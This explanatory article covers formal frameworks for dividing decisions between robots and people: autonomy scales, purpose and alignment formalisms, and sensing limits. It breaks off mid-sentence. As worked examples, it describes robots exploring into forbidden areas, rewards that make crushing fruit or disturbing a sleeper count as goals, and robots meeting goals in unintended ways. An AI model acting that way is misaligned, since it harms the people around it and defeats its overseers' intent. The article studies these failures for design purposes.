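# Formal frameworks for balancing robot autonomy and human control

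## What autonomy and human control mean for a robot

A robot's autonomy is the range of decisions it may make without asking a person. Human control is people's ability to set the robot's purpose, rule out some actions, and take over while it works. Designers can use planning, control theory and formal verification (the use of mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified) to define the boundary between the two, build it into a robot, and test whether it holds.

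A robot with a wheeled base, a camera and one arm might sort fruit in the back room of a shop. It has to decide alone how hard to squeeze a pear, because the grip needs correcting many times a second and no worker could keep up. When it only half recognises a fruit, such as a quince that might be a pear, it can share the decision by proposing a crate for a worker to confirm or correct. It can leave a person to decide whether to throw out a tray of bruised peaches, since the shop bears the loss and somebody may want them for jam. The hardware does not require this division. The same robot could throw out the peaches without asking, and a nervous owner could insist on approving every crate.

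Roboticists disagree on how much the word "autonomy" should cover. In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2012), Beer, Fisk and Rogers collected definitions from the literature. Under some, a human operator assigns the robot's goals, and under others the robot pursues its own agenda. Their own definition covers both cases, describing autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan, and act towards a goal, "either given to or created by the robot", with little or no outside control. If a shop owner tells a robot to put pears in the left crate, it can surprise the owner only in how it does so, but a robot that generates its own goals may also do things the owner never asked for, such as practising opening the till drawer.

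### Architecture, states and rewards

A robot architecture divides the control system into parts and sets the rules for how they exchange information and which part decides. Goodrich and Schultz describe the main designs in the *Autonomy* chapter of their survey of human-robot interaction. Early robots such as Shakey followed a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, Ronald Arkin and others introduced behaviour-based robotics, in which small modules map sensor readings straight to movements, sometimes with no internal model of the world. Many later architectures are hybrids, with a planning layer on top of a reactive one. In the fruit robot, the lower layer loosens the gripper when the force reading jumps, while the upper layer chooses which crate to fill next. A worker's instruction normally enters at the top. The reactive cycle takes only milliseconds, according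 to Beer and colleagues, so people can limit it only in advance.

A state is a full description of the situation, including the position of every fruit, crate and person and the charge left in the battery. The robot receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image, which may be noisy or incomplete. An action is something the robot can do, and a policy is a rule, written π(a | s), that gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after the robot acts. States, actions, a transition function and rewards or costs make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

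In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) base their account of what people want from robots on this formalism and distinguish utility from reward. Utility measures how desirable a situation is, and reward scores a transition from one observation, through an action, to the next. A crate full of pears has utility for as long as it stands there, while the robot receives reward for the move that filled it. This distinction lets a shop owner say which end results are good without knowing how the arm should move.

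Some robots learn with no assigned task, which is called open-ended learning. Baldassarre and colleagues describe an idealised version with two phases. In the intrinsic phase the robot explores without instructions. In the extrinsic phase it receives tasks drawn at random from all those a user might set in that environment, and its average score measures how useful the exploration was. The robot should therefore look for

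θ* = the value of θ that maximises E[R(g)]

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of its controller, g for a goal drawn from the distribution τ of possible goals, and R(g) for the total reward it collects when pursuing that goal. The expectation E averages over the draw of goals and over the actions the policy selects.

The robot receives no rewards in the intrinsic phase, so designers build in intrinsic motivations, which are learning signals that depend on the robot's own gain in knowledge or skill. A novelty signal would draw the fruit robot to the first dragon fruit it encounters. A surprise signal grows with the robot's prediction error, as when a ripe plum unexpectedly bursts in its gripper. A competence signal responds to improvement, so the robot keeps practicing with pears while its grip on them is getting better.

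### The autonomy-alignment problem

A curious robot given a few objects on a laboratory table will probably learn whatever its user later asks for, because there is little else to learn. A shop offers far more to learn. A robot that seeks surprise can keep bursting plums there, because each one bursts differently. It may also search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room, to use examples from Baldassarre and colleagues. The formula above does not prevent any of this, because τ covers every task the environment allows and no term marks an action as off limits.

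They call the difficulty the autonomy-alignment problem. The robot must pursue some objectives and must not do certain things, but it may explore and choose for itself in the free space between them. For the fruit robot, sorting crates is an objective, touching customers' bags is prohibited, and practising with empty boxes after closing time is in the free space. If the owner specifies every movement, no free space remains, and the robot is an ordinary programmed machine that cannot handle a new kind of packaging. They divide the problem into four parts: choosing between competing purposes, matching the robot's version of a purpose to the person's, turning a general purpose into concrete goals in a particular place, and learning to achieve those goals.

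The concern also applies to AI systems that are not physical robots. The position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026) argues that the defining properties of open-ended systems create safety problems, including a loss of predictability and difficulty in keeping effective control. On this view, designers cannot rely on better learning algorithms to solve these problems, because a system that keeps producing new behaviour will keep producing behaviour nobody has checked.

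Baldassarre and colleagues compare the autonomy-alignment problem with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The system has to try new actions to find better ones, but it also has to use the best action it has found so far. Similarly, a robot that only works on its user's current requests learns little that would help with later ones, but if it only follows its curiosity, it learns skills nobody wants.

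Balancing autonomy and control is only partly like balancing exploration and exploitation. Exploration and exploitation serve the same reward, so a learner can in principle work out which mixture yields the most reward over time. A shop owner's wishes, however, lie outside the robot, which has only a representation of them. If that representation is wrong, pursuing it more efficiently makes things worse. Prohibitions also don't fit the idea of a trade-off. If a robot is forbidden to open customers' bags, nothing it could learn about zips makes up for opening one. And sometimes autonomy and control don't conflict. A user may want the robot to learn every skill it can in handling fruit and vegetables, and that purpose directs its exploration without dictating individual moves.

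### Control beforehand and control during operation

People can control a robot both before it starts work and while it works. Beforehand, they can give it purposes (which are formally defined), rank those purposes by priority, and write rules. While it works, they can make requests, share in commanding its movements, or override it. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) similarly distinguishes human involvement before runtime from involvement at runtime.

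The two kinds of control fail in different ways. If an owner decides in March that the fruit robot must stay out of the customer area, that rule still applies in August, when the owner is on holiday and nobody is watching, and the robot can apply it as fast as it moves. But a rule covers only the cases its author thought of. A person controlling the robot during operation can respond to other cases, such as a toddler who has wandered into the back room, but only if that person is watching, understands what the robot is doing and has time to act.

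How often someone must watch a robot depends on its neglect tolerance, which Goodrich and Schultz describe as the length of time people can leave it without interaction. A fruit robot that runs well for a morning leaves a worker free for other tasks, unlike one that needs help every two minutes, but it also gives the worker more opportunity to stop paying attention. Beer and colleagues report two relevant experiments. In one, a robot helped people assemble Lego, and those who perceived it as more autonomous blamed themselves less for mistakes. In the other, operators whom the experimenters held accountable for overall performance overlooked fewer failures of an automated system. Together, the experiments suggest that greater autonomy may weaken the sense of responsibility that makes people good overseers, although neither tested both autonomy's effect on responsibility and responsibility's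 effect on oversight.

In practice, the two kinds of control influence each other. A runtime supervisor, a separate component that blocks or replaces forbidden commands, acts during operation on rules that somebody wrote earlier. People also revise what they specify after seeing how the robot operates. Baldassarre and colleagues sketch an example in which a user asks a robot to visit people in the daytime. The robot does this so persistently that it neglects recharging, and at night it passes close to someone asleep. The user then changes the robot's behaviour without operating it directly, by lowering the priority of visits and attaching a negative utility to approaching people after dark.

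### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale for dividing work between human and computer comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate manipulators and sensors at a distance. The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always reports to the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

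The scale describes decisions and actions in the most detail, and covers little of who gathers and interprets the information behind them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addressed this by separating four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Within one system, each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

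The fruit robot shows why the separation matters. Suppose it scans the trays and identifies the fruit without help, then suggests a crate for each item. Once a worker approves, it moves the fruit unaided. Rated on the ten-point scale for each function, it scores 10 for acquisition, 10 for analysis, 5 for decision and 10 for action. The average is 8.75, close to the level at which a computer acts as it likes and reports if it chooses, yet this robot cannot move any fruit without permission. Calling it a level 5 robot is better, but hides the fact that nobody checks its perception. If the camera mistakes an unripe lemon for a lime, the worker reads "lime, crate 4" on a screen and approves it, with less control over the outcome than a rating of 5 implies. Goodrich and Schultz report a related observation by Miller and Parasuraman, that such scales work best on each subtask separately and that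 a single level for a whole task is an average.

Scales made for robots added other dimensions. Huang and colleagues, working mainly on military vehicles, rated autonomy by the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the amount of human interaction. Beer and colleagues point out that Huang's group had not settled how to combine the three into an overall level. Beer and colleagues instead assess how much of the sensing, planning and acting the robot does for a given task and environment. By that measure, a robot vacuum cleaner counts as autonomous when cleaning a flat floor but only partly autonomous when the job includes emptying its dirt bin, and it cannot clean stairs at all.

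Huang's group also expected human-robot interaction to decrease as autonomy rises. Other researchers expected it to increase, reasoning that a robot working among people needs more sophisticated ways of dealing with them. Beer and colleagues think autonomy changes the nature of the interaction, not whether it occurs. That seems right for the shop, where a robot that drives itself among the staff needs no joystick but does have to stay out of their way.

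Kim and colleagues put human and robot involvement on separate axes, within a taxonomy of six forms of autonomy, because they don't think more of one necessarily means less of the other. A teleoperated robot and a swarm of drones may both need heavy human involvement, but the drones also pursue goals themselves, while the teleoperated robot does nothing unless someone drives it. Of the 500 papers they reviewed, 238 used the word "autonomy" only as a label, and 235 stated or implied a definition. This loose usage may explain why one study they cite found that more autonomy increased trust in a robot and another found that it reduced trust. They suggest that the first measured freedom from human intervention and the second measured the robot's cognitive abilities.

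In a reply to comments by the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that even models that separate functions may not describe what operators actually do in complex systems, and that predictions then differ from observations. The four functions give designers a good checklist of what to allocate, but they are weaker evidence about how a tired worker will behave at the approval screen.

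### Who changes the level

A robot's level of autonomy can change during a task. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) sorts systems by who may change it. In a human-initiated system, only the person can, as when a worker sees a delivery of soft figs and switches the fruit robot to approval mode. In a robot-initiated system, the robot makes the change. One excavator in the review plans its own digging in contaminated soil and can ask an operator for help when its probability of success drops. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the robot can change the level. The review treats shared control as a separate category because the person and the robot work on the task together and the level doesn't have to change.

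Letting a robot change its own level of autonomy is useful when people are slow to notice a problem or hard to reach. Contreras and colleagues suggest that a remotely operated machine could switch to its own control when the communication delay grows too long. The robot must also recognise the limits of its competence, which is one reason researchers have built levels of autonomy into planning models. According to Beer and colleagues, designers still need to work out what should trigger a switch and how to tell the user that one has happened. Without that feedback, a worker who believes the fruit robot is still waiting for approval may have a hand in the crate when the arm comes down.

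## Writing a purpose in formal terms

A robot first needs some statement of what people want from it, whoever may change its level of autonomy. A shop owner might ask for "fruit sorted into containers" and expect the phrase to mean the same thing next year in bigger premises. The phrase mentions no particular crate or room, but the robot's arm can only move the pears in front of it. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) connects the general request to the particular situation with definitions on three levels: what the human wants, how the robot represents it, and which states of a particular domain satisfy it. A domain is one environment together with the robot's own body. The paper first appeared in March 2024, and its April 2025 revision changed some of the definitions and much of the vocabulary.

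### From a person's purpose to states of the world

Let S be the set of all possible states of one domain. A person sees only part of any state. The function view(s) gives a person's observation of state s, such as the bench and crates seen from the doorway, and O is the set of all such observations.

Most of what the owner sees is irrelevant to whether the fruit is sorted. An encoding space, E, is an abstract space that keeps only the features a purpose depends on, and the function enc(o) maps an observation o to a point in that space. For sorted fruit, E can be the numbers from 0 to 1, with enc(o) as the share of the fruit that is in a container with only its own kind. A person can calculate that share in a shop, an orchard or a kitchen, so the purpose does not depend on any one domain.

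A utility function u(e) gives each point of E a number, which is positive if the person wants that outcome, negative if they want to avoid it and zero if they don't care. Suppose the owner cares only about a finished job, so that u(1) = 1 and u(e) = 0 for anything less. The purpose is then

P = { e in E : u(e) ≠ 0 }

or, in words, the set of all encodings whose utility is not zero. For the fruit, P contains the single point 1.

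In each domain the purpose induces a goal, which is the set of observations that fulfil it:

G = { o in O : enc(o) in P }

The matching state-goal is the set of states that produce those observations:

S* = { s in S : view(s) in G }

In the shop, G contains every observation of the room with all the fruit correctly boxed, and S* contains every physical arrangement that would produce one of those observations. Each observation in G has the same utility as its encoding.

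Suppose the shop has four pears, four limes, four plums and three crates, and a kitchen has two apples, two pears and two bowls.

| Domain | State | Encoding | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | All twelve fruits on the bench | 0 | 0 |
| Shop | Pears in the left crate, limes in the middle, plums on the right | 1 | 1 |
| Shop | Plums in the left crate, pears in the middle, limes on the right | 1 | 1 |
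| Shop | As in the second row, but with one plum among the limes | 7/12 | 0 |
| Kitchen | All four fruits on the worktop | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | Apples in the blue bowl, pears in the white bowl | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | Apples in the blue bowl, one pear in the white bowl, one on the worktop | 3/4 | 0 |

If we ignore how the fruits lie within a crate, the shop's state-goal has six arrangements, one for each way of assigning three kinds of fruit to three crates, and the kitchen's has two. The owner did not have to list any of these arrangements.

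The owner needs to choose the utility function carefully, because any state with nonzero utility belongs to the purpose. If the owner gave partial credit by setting u(e) = e, a state with one lime in a crate and eleven fruits still on the bench would have a utility of 1/12, or about 0.08. That state would belong to the purpose, just as a finished job does.

The definition of the state-goal also has a technical gap. Baldassarre and colleagues treat perception as noisy, so view(s) is a probability distribution over observations, but the formula for S* uses it as a single observation. The formula works if each state always produces the same observation. Otherwise the designer has to add a threshold, for example by admitting a state to S* if it produces an observation in G at least 95% of the time.

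### The robot's needs and missions

The robot has its own observations O′, which come from its cameras and force sensors, and its own encoding spaces E′. A robot purpose is again a set of points in an encoding space. It is either a need or a mission, depending on where its utilities come from. (The 2024 version called both of them "desires".)

A need is a robot purpose that the designer hardwires before the robot starts work. The designer writes the utility function u′ by hand, and the need is

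N = { e′ in E′ : u′(e′) ≠ 0 }

The standard example is a robot's battery. In the 2024 version, touching the charger has a utility of 0.7 when the battery is at 0.3 of its capacity and 0 when it is full.

A mission is a robot purpose acquired during operation, usually from a user, and its utilities derive from the user's. An alignment function a(e′) translates each of the robot's encodings into one of the person's. The mission is

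M = { e′ in E′ : a(e′) in P }

so it contains every robot encoding that translates into a point of the human purpose. Each point takes over the human utility, u′(e′) = u(a(e′)). The fruit robot might encode a scene as two numbers, k fruits out of place among t fruits in total. Then a(k, t) = 1 − k/t. The pair (3, 12) translates into 0.75, which is outside the owner's purpose, and (0, 12) translates into 1, which is inside it. The robot's mission is therefore every pair with k = 0. Its goal and state-goal in each domain follow by the same steps as the person's, using what the robot observes. All this assumes that somebody knows the function a. The owner's encoding space is in the owner's head, so a designer has to check separately that the robot's purpose matches the person's.

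Some needs are implicit, such as an obstacle-avoidance reflex that may be part of the control code with no utility function that anyone could inspect. Explicit needs have an encoding space and a utility function, and designers can use them for safety and ethical constraints, often with a high priority. A need can also be what Baldassarre and colleagues call a meta-purpose, such as a need to interact with users to acquire missions. In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) built such a need, which prompts the robot to ask for clarification until it has a coherent version of the user's purpose.

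Users can convey missions by instruction or demonstration, but a robot may also generate its own missions to help it achieve something else. To keep up with deliveries, the fruit robot might adopt the mission of always having an empty crate within reach. It would need a new encoding space and utility function, which Baldassarre and colleagues consider difficult for a robot to create. They suggest using a general-purpose space such as natural language, perhaps with the help of a large language model. The formula for M does not cover self-generated missions, because no point of the owner's purpose corresponds to an empty crate. A designer who wants to control such missions needs another test, such as whether they help with the mission they are supposed to serve.

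Robot purposes can also be divided into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. An extrinsic purpose is to produce an effect in the physical or social world, such as sorting fruit (an operational purpose) or entertaining children (a social one). Baldassarre and colleagues also count homeostatic needs, which keep the robot in working order, as extrinsic. The encoding space for these needs might have one dimension each for the battery, the wheels and the gripper. An intrinsic purpose is to gain knowledge or skill. Its utility can be the expected information gain, which is the expected drop in the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the robot's model of the world. For example, if the robot's model makes it equally likely that a quince needs the grip for pears or the grip for apples, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A test squeeze that would leave the robot 90% sure of one grip or the other would reduce this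 to about 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is about 0.53 bits. The source of a purpose doesn't determine whether it is extrinsic or intrinsic, since charging the battery and satisfying curiosity are both needs but only charging is extrinsic.

In running systems, designers often express needs and missions through drives. A drive is a number that measures how far a purpose is from being satisfied, with zero meaning satisfied. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues give a worked set for a robot that has to put a red apple on the right side of a table and a green one on the left. The drive for placing the red apple is

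max(0, 0.5 − x)

where x is the apple's position from left to right and 0.5 is the middle of the table. With the apple at x = 0.2 the drive is 0.3. It shrinks as the apple moves right and reaches zero at the middle. The robot thus gets guidance from every position on the table, whereas the owner's all-or-nothing utility gives none until the last fruit is in its crate. The drive depends only on x, however, so an apple that rolled off the right-hand edge would satisfy it too.

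Drives decrease with satisfaction, whereas utilities increase. If a designer put a drive into the formula for P in place of a utility, the purpose would therefore contain every unsatisfied point and exclude the satisfied one. With drives, the goal is the set of observations for which the drive equals zero.

### One good outcome or all of them

The size of a purpose's state-goal partly determines how much freedom the robot has. If the purpose is "fruit sorted into containers", the shop robot can choose among six arrangements. If the owner also wants the pears on the left, two remain, and if the owner assigns all three crates, the robot has nothing left to choose. The owner must also decide whether the robot has to be good at one of the permitted arrangements or at all of them.

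An owner who just wants a tidy back room will be satisfied with one. Let R(o′) be the robot's competence at producing an observation o′, for instance the probability that it does so within a trial of fixed length, and let c be the lowest acceptable competence. Let view′(s) be the robot's observation of state s. The one-outcome condition is

there is a state s such that enc(view(s)) is in P and R(view′(s)) > c

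The first half of the condition depends on what the person sees, and the second half depends on what the robot can do. To meet the condition, the robot can look for the goal observation it produces most reliably and ignore the other goal observations.

Another owner may not know yet which arrangement will be needed, because it depends on which crates the van brings back. This owner wants the robot to master the whole class in advance and will pick a particular case later. Baldassarre and colleagues print the condition for this as

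for all s: enc(view(s)) is in P and R(view′(s)) > c

If s ranges over all the states of the domain, the printed condition can almost never hold, since it requires every state to fulfil the purpose, including the one with all the fruit on the bench. Their explanation in words is that the robot should master every point that fulfils the purpose, which is an implication:

for all s: if enc(view(s)) is in P, then R(view′(s)) > c

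Read this way, the condition requires competence at all six sorted states and does not apply to unsorted ones. An implication is also true when nothing satisfies its first half. So in a kitchen with fruit but no containers, where no state fulfils the purpose, even a robot that can do nothing meets the all-outcomes condition. The designer should therefore also require that the state-goal is not empty.

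Robots need something to maximise while they learn, and for the all-outcomes case Baldassarre and colleagues propose competence averaged over the goal:

θ* = the value of θ that maximises ∫ R(o′) do′ / ∫ do′, with both integrals taken over the robot's goal G′

As before, θ stands for the controller's adjustable parameters. The integral in the numerator adds up the robot's competence across all the observations in its goal, and the one in the denominator measures the size of the goal. If the six arrangements each produce the same number of observations, the ratio is the mean of six competence values, one for each arrangement.

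A robot that meets the condition can have a lower mean than one that does not. Suppose the lowest acceptable competence is 0.8. Robot A always succeeds at five of six arrangements and never at the sixth, so its mean is 5/6, or about 0.83. Robot B succeeds at each arrangement 81% of the time, so its mean is 0.81. Only B satisfies the all-outcomes condition, but A has the higher mean. A designer who wants a guarantee for every case could instead maximise the lowest competence, which is 0 for A and 0.81 for B. The mean fits a looser aim that Baldassarre and colleagues also mention, which is for the robot to master as many outcomes as possible. Because the mean is taken over observations, it also gives more weight to an arrangement that the camera can see in many different ways, whether or not the owner is more likely to ask for it.

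The paper calls the one-outcome case "extrinsic" and the all-outcomes case "intrinsic", a term from open-ended learning. These labels are confusing because mastering all six ways of sorting fruit is still an extrinsic purpose in the paper's taxonomy.

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested the idea of a purpose as a class of tasks. They gave a simulated robot arm either the purpose "learn to manipulate blue objects" or the same purpose for green ones. The table held a blue, a green and a red cube and two boxes. During learning, the robot did not know which tasks it would be tested on. The test had 24 goals, each given as an image. Six were arm postures, and each purpose had nine goals involving the cube of its color: one of reaching it, four of pushing it and four of putting it in a box. A robot's average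 score on the nine goals for its purpose is a small-sample version of the ratio above.

The robots with a purpose clearly outperformed those using two existing open-ended learning methods on the goals that belonged to that purpose. They learned to pick up the relevant cube and place it in a box, which robots using the other methods had not begun to learn, but they did somewhat worse with the other cube. This trade-off is what one would expect if a purpose concentrates limited practice time on some of the possible tasks. The comparison rests on three simulated training runs per condition (nine for one of the existing methods). Cartoni and colleagues report averages for each type of task, so the results don't establish that the robot was competent at every goal in the class.

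### Outcomes the person wants to avoid

Baldassarre and colleagues define a purpose to include every point with nonzero utility, whether positive or negative. They allow negative utilities, which they call critical for safety, so that people can state what a robot must avoid. But their later formulas treat every point of a purpose as something to achieve, including those with negative utility.

Suppose the shop owner also objects to crushed fruit. The encoding then needs a second number, which is 1 if any fruit is crushed and 0 otherwise. The owner gives a utility of 1 to (1, 0), meaning everything is sorted and nothing is crushed, −2 to any encoding with crushed fruit, and 0 to the rest. By the definition, P now contains (1, 0) and every encoding with crushed fruit, so the goal includes observations of crushed fruit. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest teaching the robot with a reward of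 1 for any observation in the goal and 0 for any other. The robot would then earn as much for crushing a plum as for sorting all twelve fruits, which is much harder.

The error can change which behaviour the robot learns. Suppose that working fast leaves the fruit sorted and intact in 60% of trials, crushes something in 30%, and leaves the job unfinished in 10%. For working carefully, the figures are 70%, 2% and 28%. The printed reward averages 0.90 for working fast and 0.72 for working carefully, so the robot learns to work fast. If the reward is instead the utility that each observation inherits, working fast averages 0.60 − 2 × 0.30 = 0 and working carefully averages 0.70 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.66, so the robot learns to work carefully.

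The paper's example of a robot that visits people has the same problem. After the user attaches a negative utility to approaching people at night, disturbing a sleeper becomes a goal of the mission, with a printed reward of 1. This is obviously unintended, since the same passage describes goals as "desirable subsets of observations", but the formula does not include that requirement.

Baldassarre and colleagues introduce the one-outcome and all-outcomes conditions under the simplifying assumption that every point of the purpose has the same utility. This assumption rules out a purpose that mixes wanted and unwanted outcomes, but it still allows one that consists only of outcomes to avoid. If the owner gives −1 to every state in which the robot is in the customer area, all the utilities are equal, and the robot meets the one-outcome condition by reliably driving into the customer area.

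To repair the definitions, a designer can split the purpose by sign:

P⁺ = { e in E : u(e) > 0 }

P⁻ = { e in E : u(e) < 0 }

P⁺ contains what the person wants and P⁻ what they want to avoid. Goals to achieve, competence conditions and the average in the learning objective should all use P⁺. The reward can be the inherited utility, which is positive for P⁺ and negative for P⁻. P⁻ also needs its own condition, such as a fixed limit on the probability of ending up anywhere in P⁻ during a trial. The limit has to apply to the whole set, because fifty ways to crush a fruit, each with an acceptable-looking probability of 1%, could together spoil up to half the trials. A negative reward can't replace this condition, because a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it.

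The 2024 version came closer to the repair in its worked scenario, where the robot stored as goals only states with utility above zero and lost 10 points for visiting a sleeping person. The April 2025 revision has the faulty formulas, and no later revision is on record. In October 2026, Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues still cited the 2025 version. Their drives avoid the error because a drive of zero always means that the mission is satisfied, and a designer could express the owner's objection as a drive that counts crushed fruits. But they tested only missions to achieve something, so their work offers no correction for purposes that combine wanted and forbidden outcomes.

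### What a set of end states leaves out

Even with the signs corrected, a purpose is a set of points, each encoding a single observation. Two afternoons that end with the same view of the same full crates therefore have the same utility, even if the robot swung a crate over a worker's head on one of them. The owner can object to a crushed plum because the damage is still visible at the end, whereas a near miss leaves no visible trace.

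Conditions that have to last cause a related difficulty. "Keep the berries below 5 °C until closing time" applies to every moment of the afternoon. The designer can encourage the robot to keep the berries cold by giving cold berries positive utility and adding it up over time. But if competence is the probability of producing a given observation within a trial, a robot that chills the berries at two o'clock and lets them warm up by three still passes. The battery need has the same problem, because a robot that charges to 90% and then runs flat in the doorway also passes for having reached a high charge.

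The missions defined by Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues also don't specify the order of steps. Each mission is a concrete end state, and the robot in the apple example has four: red apple in hand, red apple on the right, green apple in hand, and green apple on the left. A robot with one gripper can't satisfy all four at once, because it has to let go of the red apple before it can pick up the green one. The two in-hand states are really intermediate steps. The order comes from the missions' weights, which rise from 0.2 for the first to 0.8 for the last. The weights are meant to express importance, but here they also determine the order, so a user who changed a weight because one apple mattered more might also change the order of work.

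A designer can get around some of these limits by adding memory to the encoding. For example, if the encoding includes the highest temperature since noon, that one number is enough at closing time to check the whole afternoon. The encoding function then has to take in the history of observations, whereas Baldassarre and colleagues define it on one observation at a time. Each new kind of rule also needs its own memory, such as whether the robot washed the grapes before boxing them or passed a crate over anyone's head. Temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen, lets a designer write such requirements directly.

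## Checking that the robot's purpose matches the person's

A shop owner sees the back room from the doorway and the robot sees it through a camera. They share the room, but neither has access to the other's encoding of it. Baldassarre and colleagues therefore define a match through the states of the world, so that a robot purpose is aligned with a human purpose if both correspond to the same state-goal in each domain. They call this triangular alignment, with the person's purpose, the robot's purpose and the states that satisfy them as the three corners.

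### The condition for a match

Baldassarre and colleagues state the condition in words, but a formula follows from their definitions. Let H(s) = enc(view(s)) be the person's encoding of state s, and let C(s) = enc′(view′(s)) be the robot's, where enc′ maps the robot's observations into its own encoding space. As before, the alignment function a translates the robot's encodings into the person's.

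The person's state-goal is the set of states with H(s) in P. The robot's state-goal is the set of states with C(s) in M. Since M contains exactly those encodings that translate into P, the robot's state-goal is also the set of states with a(C(s)) in P. The two state-goals are therefore the same if and only if

for all s: H(s) is in P if and only if a(C(s)) is in P

This condition can fail in two ways. If a(C(s)) is in P but H(s) is not, the robot treats the job as finished when the owner would not. If H(s) is in P but a(C(s)) is not, the robot keeps rearranging fruit that the owner is already happy with.

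A perfect translation, with a(C(s)) = H(s) in every state, guarantees a match because both halves of the condition then concern the same point, but the goals can also match without one. Suppose a fruit robot records 1 when every fruit is in a crate with only its own kind and 0 otherwise, and the alignment function leaves these numbers unchanged. With one plum among the limes, the owner's encoding is 7/12 and the robot's translated encoding is 0. These differ, but neither is in P, which contains only the point 1. Both encodings are also outside P in every other unfinished state, so the goals coincide exactly.

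A perfect translation is still worth having if the purpose might change. Suppose the owner decides that half-sorted fruit is good enough, so P becomes every number from 1/2 to 1. The state with the misplaced plum now meets the owner's goal, but the cheap robot still translates it into 0. A robot with a perfect translation would match the new purpose and any other purpose defined on the same encoding space.

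In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) review more than 100 papers on how robots represent tasks. They want the person's representation to be recoverable from the robot's, meaning that some function maps the robot's representation approximately onto the person's in every state. Their alignment score is higher when the best linear mapping leaves smaller squared errors. It also penalises robot representations with many dimensions, since these can include irrelevant features.

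However, small errors can be harmful. A more precise robot might measure the sorted share correctly except when the last fruit has rolled behind a crate, when it records 1 instead of 11/12. Its squared error in that state is about 0.007, compared with about 0.84 for the cheap robot. Yet the cheap robot matches the owner's goal, while the more precise one stops too early. A score that adds up errors over all states does not show whether any error crosses the boundary of P.

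The 2024 version of the purpose framework also requires a one-to-one correspondence between the points of the two purposes, which is stricter than the formula. In the earlier encoding by numbers of misplaced and total fruits, (0, 12) and (0, 13) both translate into 1, so the correspondence is not one-to-one, even though the goals still coincide after someone adds a thirteenth fruit.

### What the robot must be able to tell apart

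An alignment function can use only what the robot encodes. If C(s₁) = C(s₂), then a(C(s₁)) = a(C(s₂)) whichever function the designer chooses, so the robot's goal contains both states or neither. This gives a sensing condition:

a matching mission can exist only if no two states with the same C(s) differ in whether H(s) is in P

The converse also holds. If there is no such pair, a designer with a complete list of states could build a matching alignment function. The function would send each robot encoding to a point in P if the corresponding states are in the owner's goal, and to a point outside P if they are not. The sensing condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for a matching mission to exist, but it doesn't help a designer find that mission without the complete list, which is usually unavailable.

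Suppose the shop has one real banana and one plastic banana from the window display. The owner wants only the real banana in the crate. The robot's camera counts the banana-shaped objects in the crate, and a scale under the crate can also measure their total weight.

| Contents of the crate | In the owner's goal? | Encoding with camera only | Encoding with camera and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 0 | (0, 0 g) |
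| Real banana | Yes | 1 | (1, 150 g) |
| Plastic banana | No | 1 | (1, 30 g) |
| Both bananas | No | 2 | (2, 180 g) |

With the camera alone, the second and third rows have the same encoding. If a(1) is in P, the robot accepts the plastic banana. If a(1) is outside P, the robot also rejects the real one and can never finish the job, because no other row is in the owner's goal. More training can't fix this. Adding the scale makes all four encodings different, so the mission can be the single point (1, 150 g).

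Whether a sensor is good enough depends on the purpose. If the owner wanted an empty crate to clean, the camera would be good enough, because only the empty crate has a count of 0. If the camera image shows a seam on the plastic banana but the software discards that detail, the designer can fix the failure by changing the encoding, without replacing the hardware. The robot could also squeeze the banana, provided its encoding covers a history of observations, as it does in the formalism of Bobu and colleagues.

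H(s) also starts from an observation, and from the doorway the owner may not be able to tell the two bananas apart either. If so, the plastic banana belongs to the owner's state-goal by definition, and a robot that puts it in the crate counts as perfectly aligned until someone discovers that the banana is plastic. Bobu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a true preference over states, which the person's representation only approximates. A designer who uses the purpose framework could instead base H(s) on what the owner would observe on close inspection.

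### Noisy sensors

Real sensors don't return the same reading every time. Suppose the scale's readings are normally distributed around the true weight with a standard deviation of 40 g, and the robot accepts a single banana if the reading is above 90 g. Both bananas are 1.5 standard deviations from this threshold, so the robot misjudges each of them about 6.7% of the time. No threshold can produce an exact match, because either banana can give a reading of 95 g.

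The designer therefore has to replace the exact condition with a limit on the probability of error, such as 1% in any state. Averaging four independent readings halves the standard deviation to 20 g and reduces the probability of error to about 0.13%, but it doesn't remove a constant bias. If the scale reads 70 g too high, the plastic banana appears to weigh about 100 g, and the robot accepts it more often than not.

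Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, calculate how much a sensor limits a robot's performance. Their upper bound holds for every possible policy, however much computing power it uses. For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, let q be the best expected reward the robot could get without looking at its sensor. Let I be the mutual information between the observation and the state, which measures how much a reading reveals. One form of their bound states that the expected reward is at most

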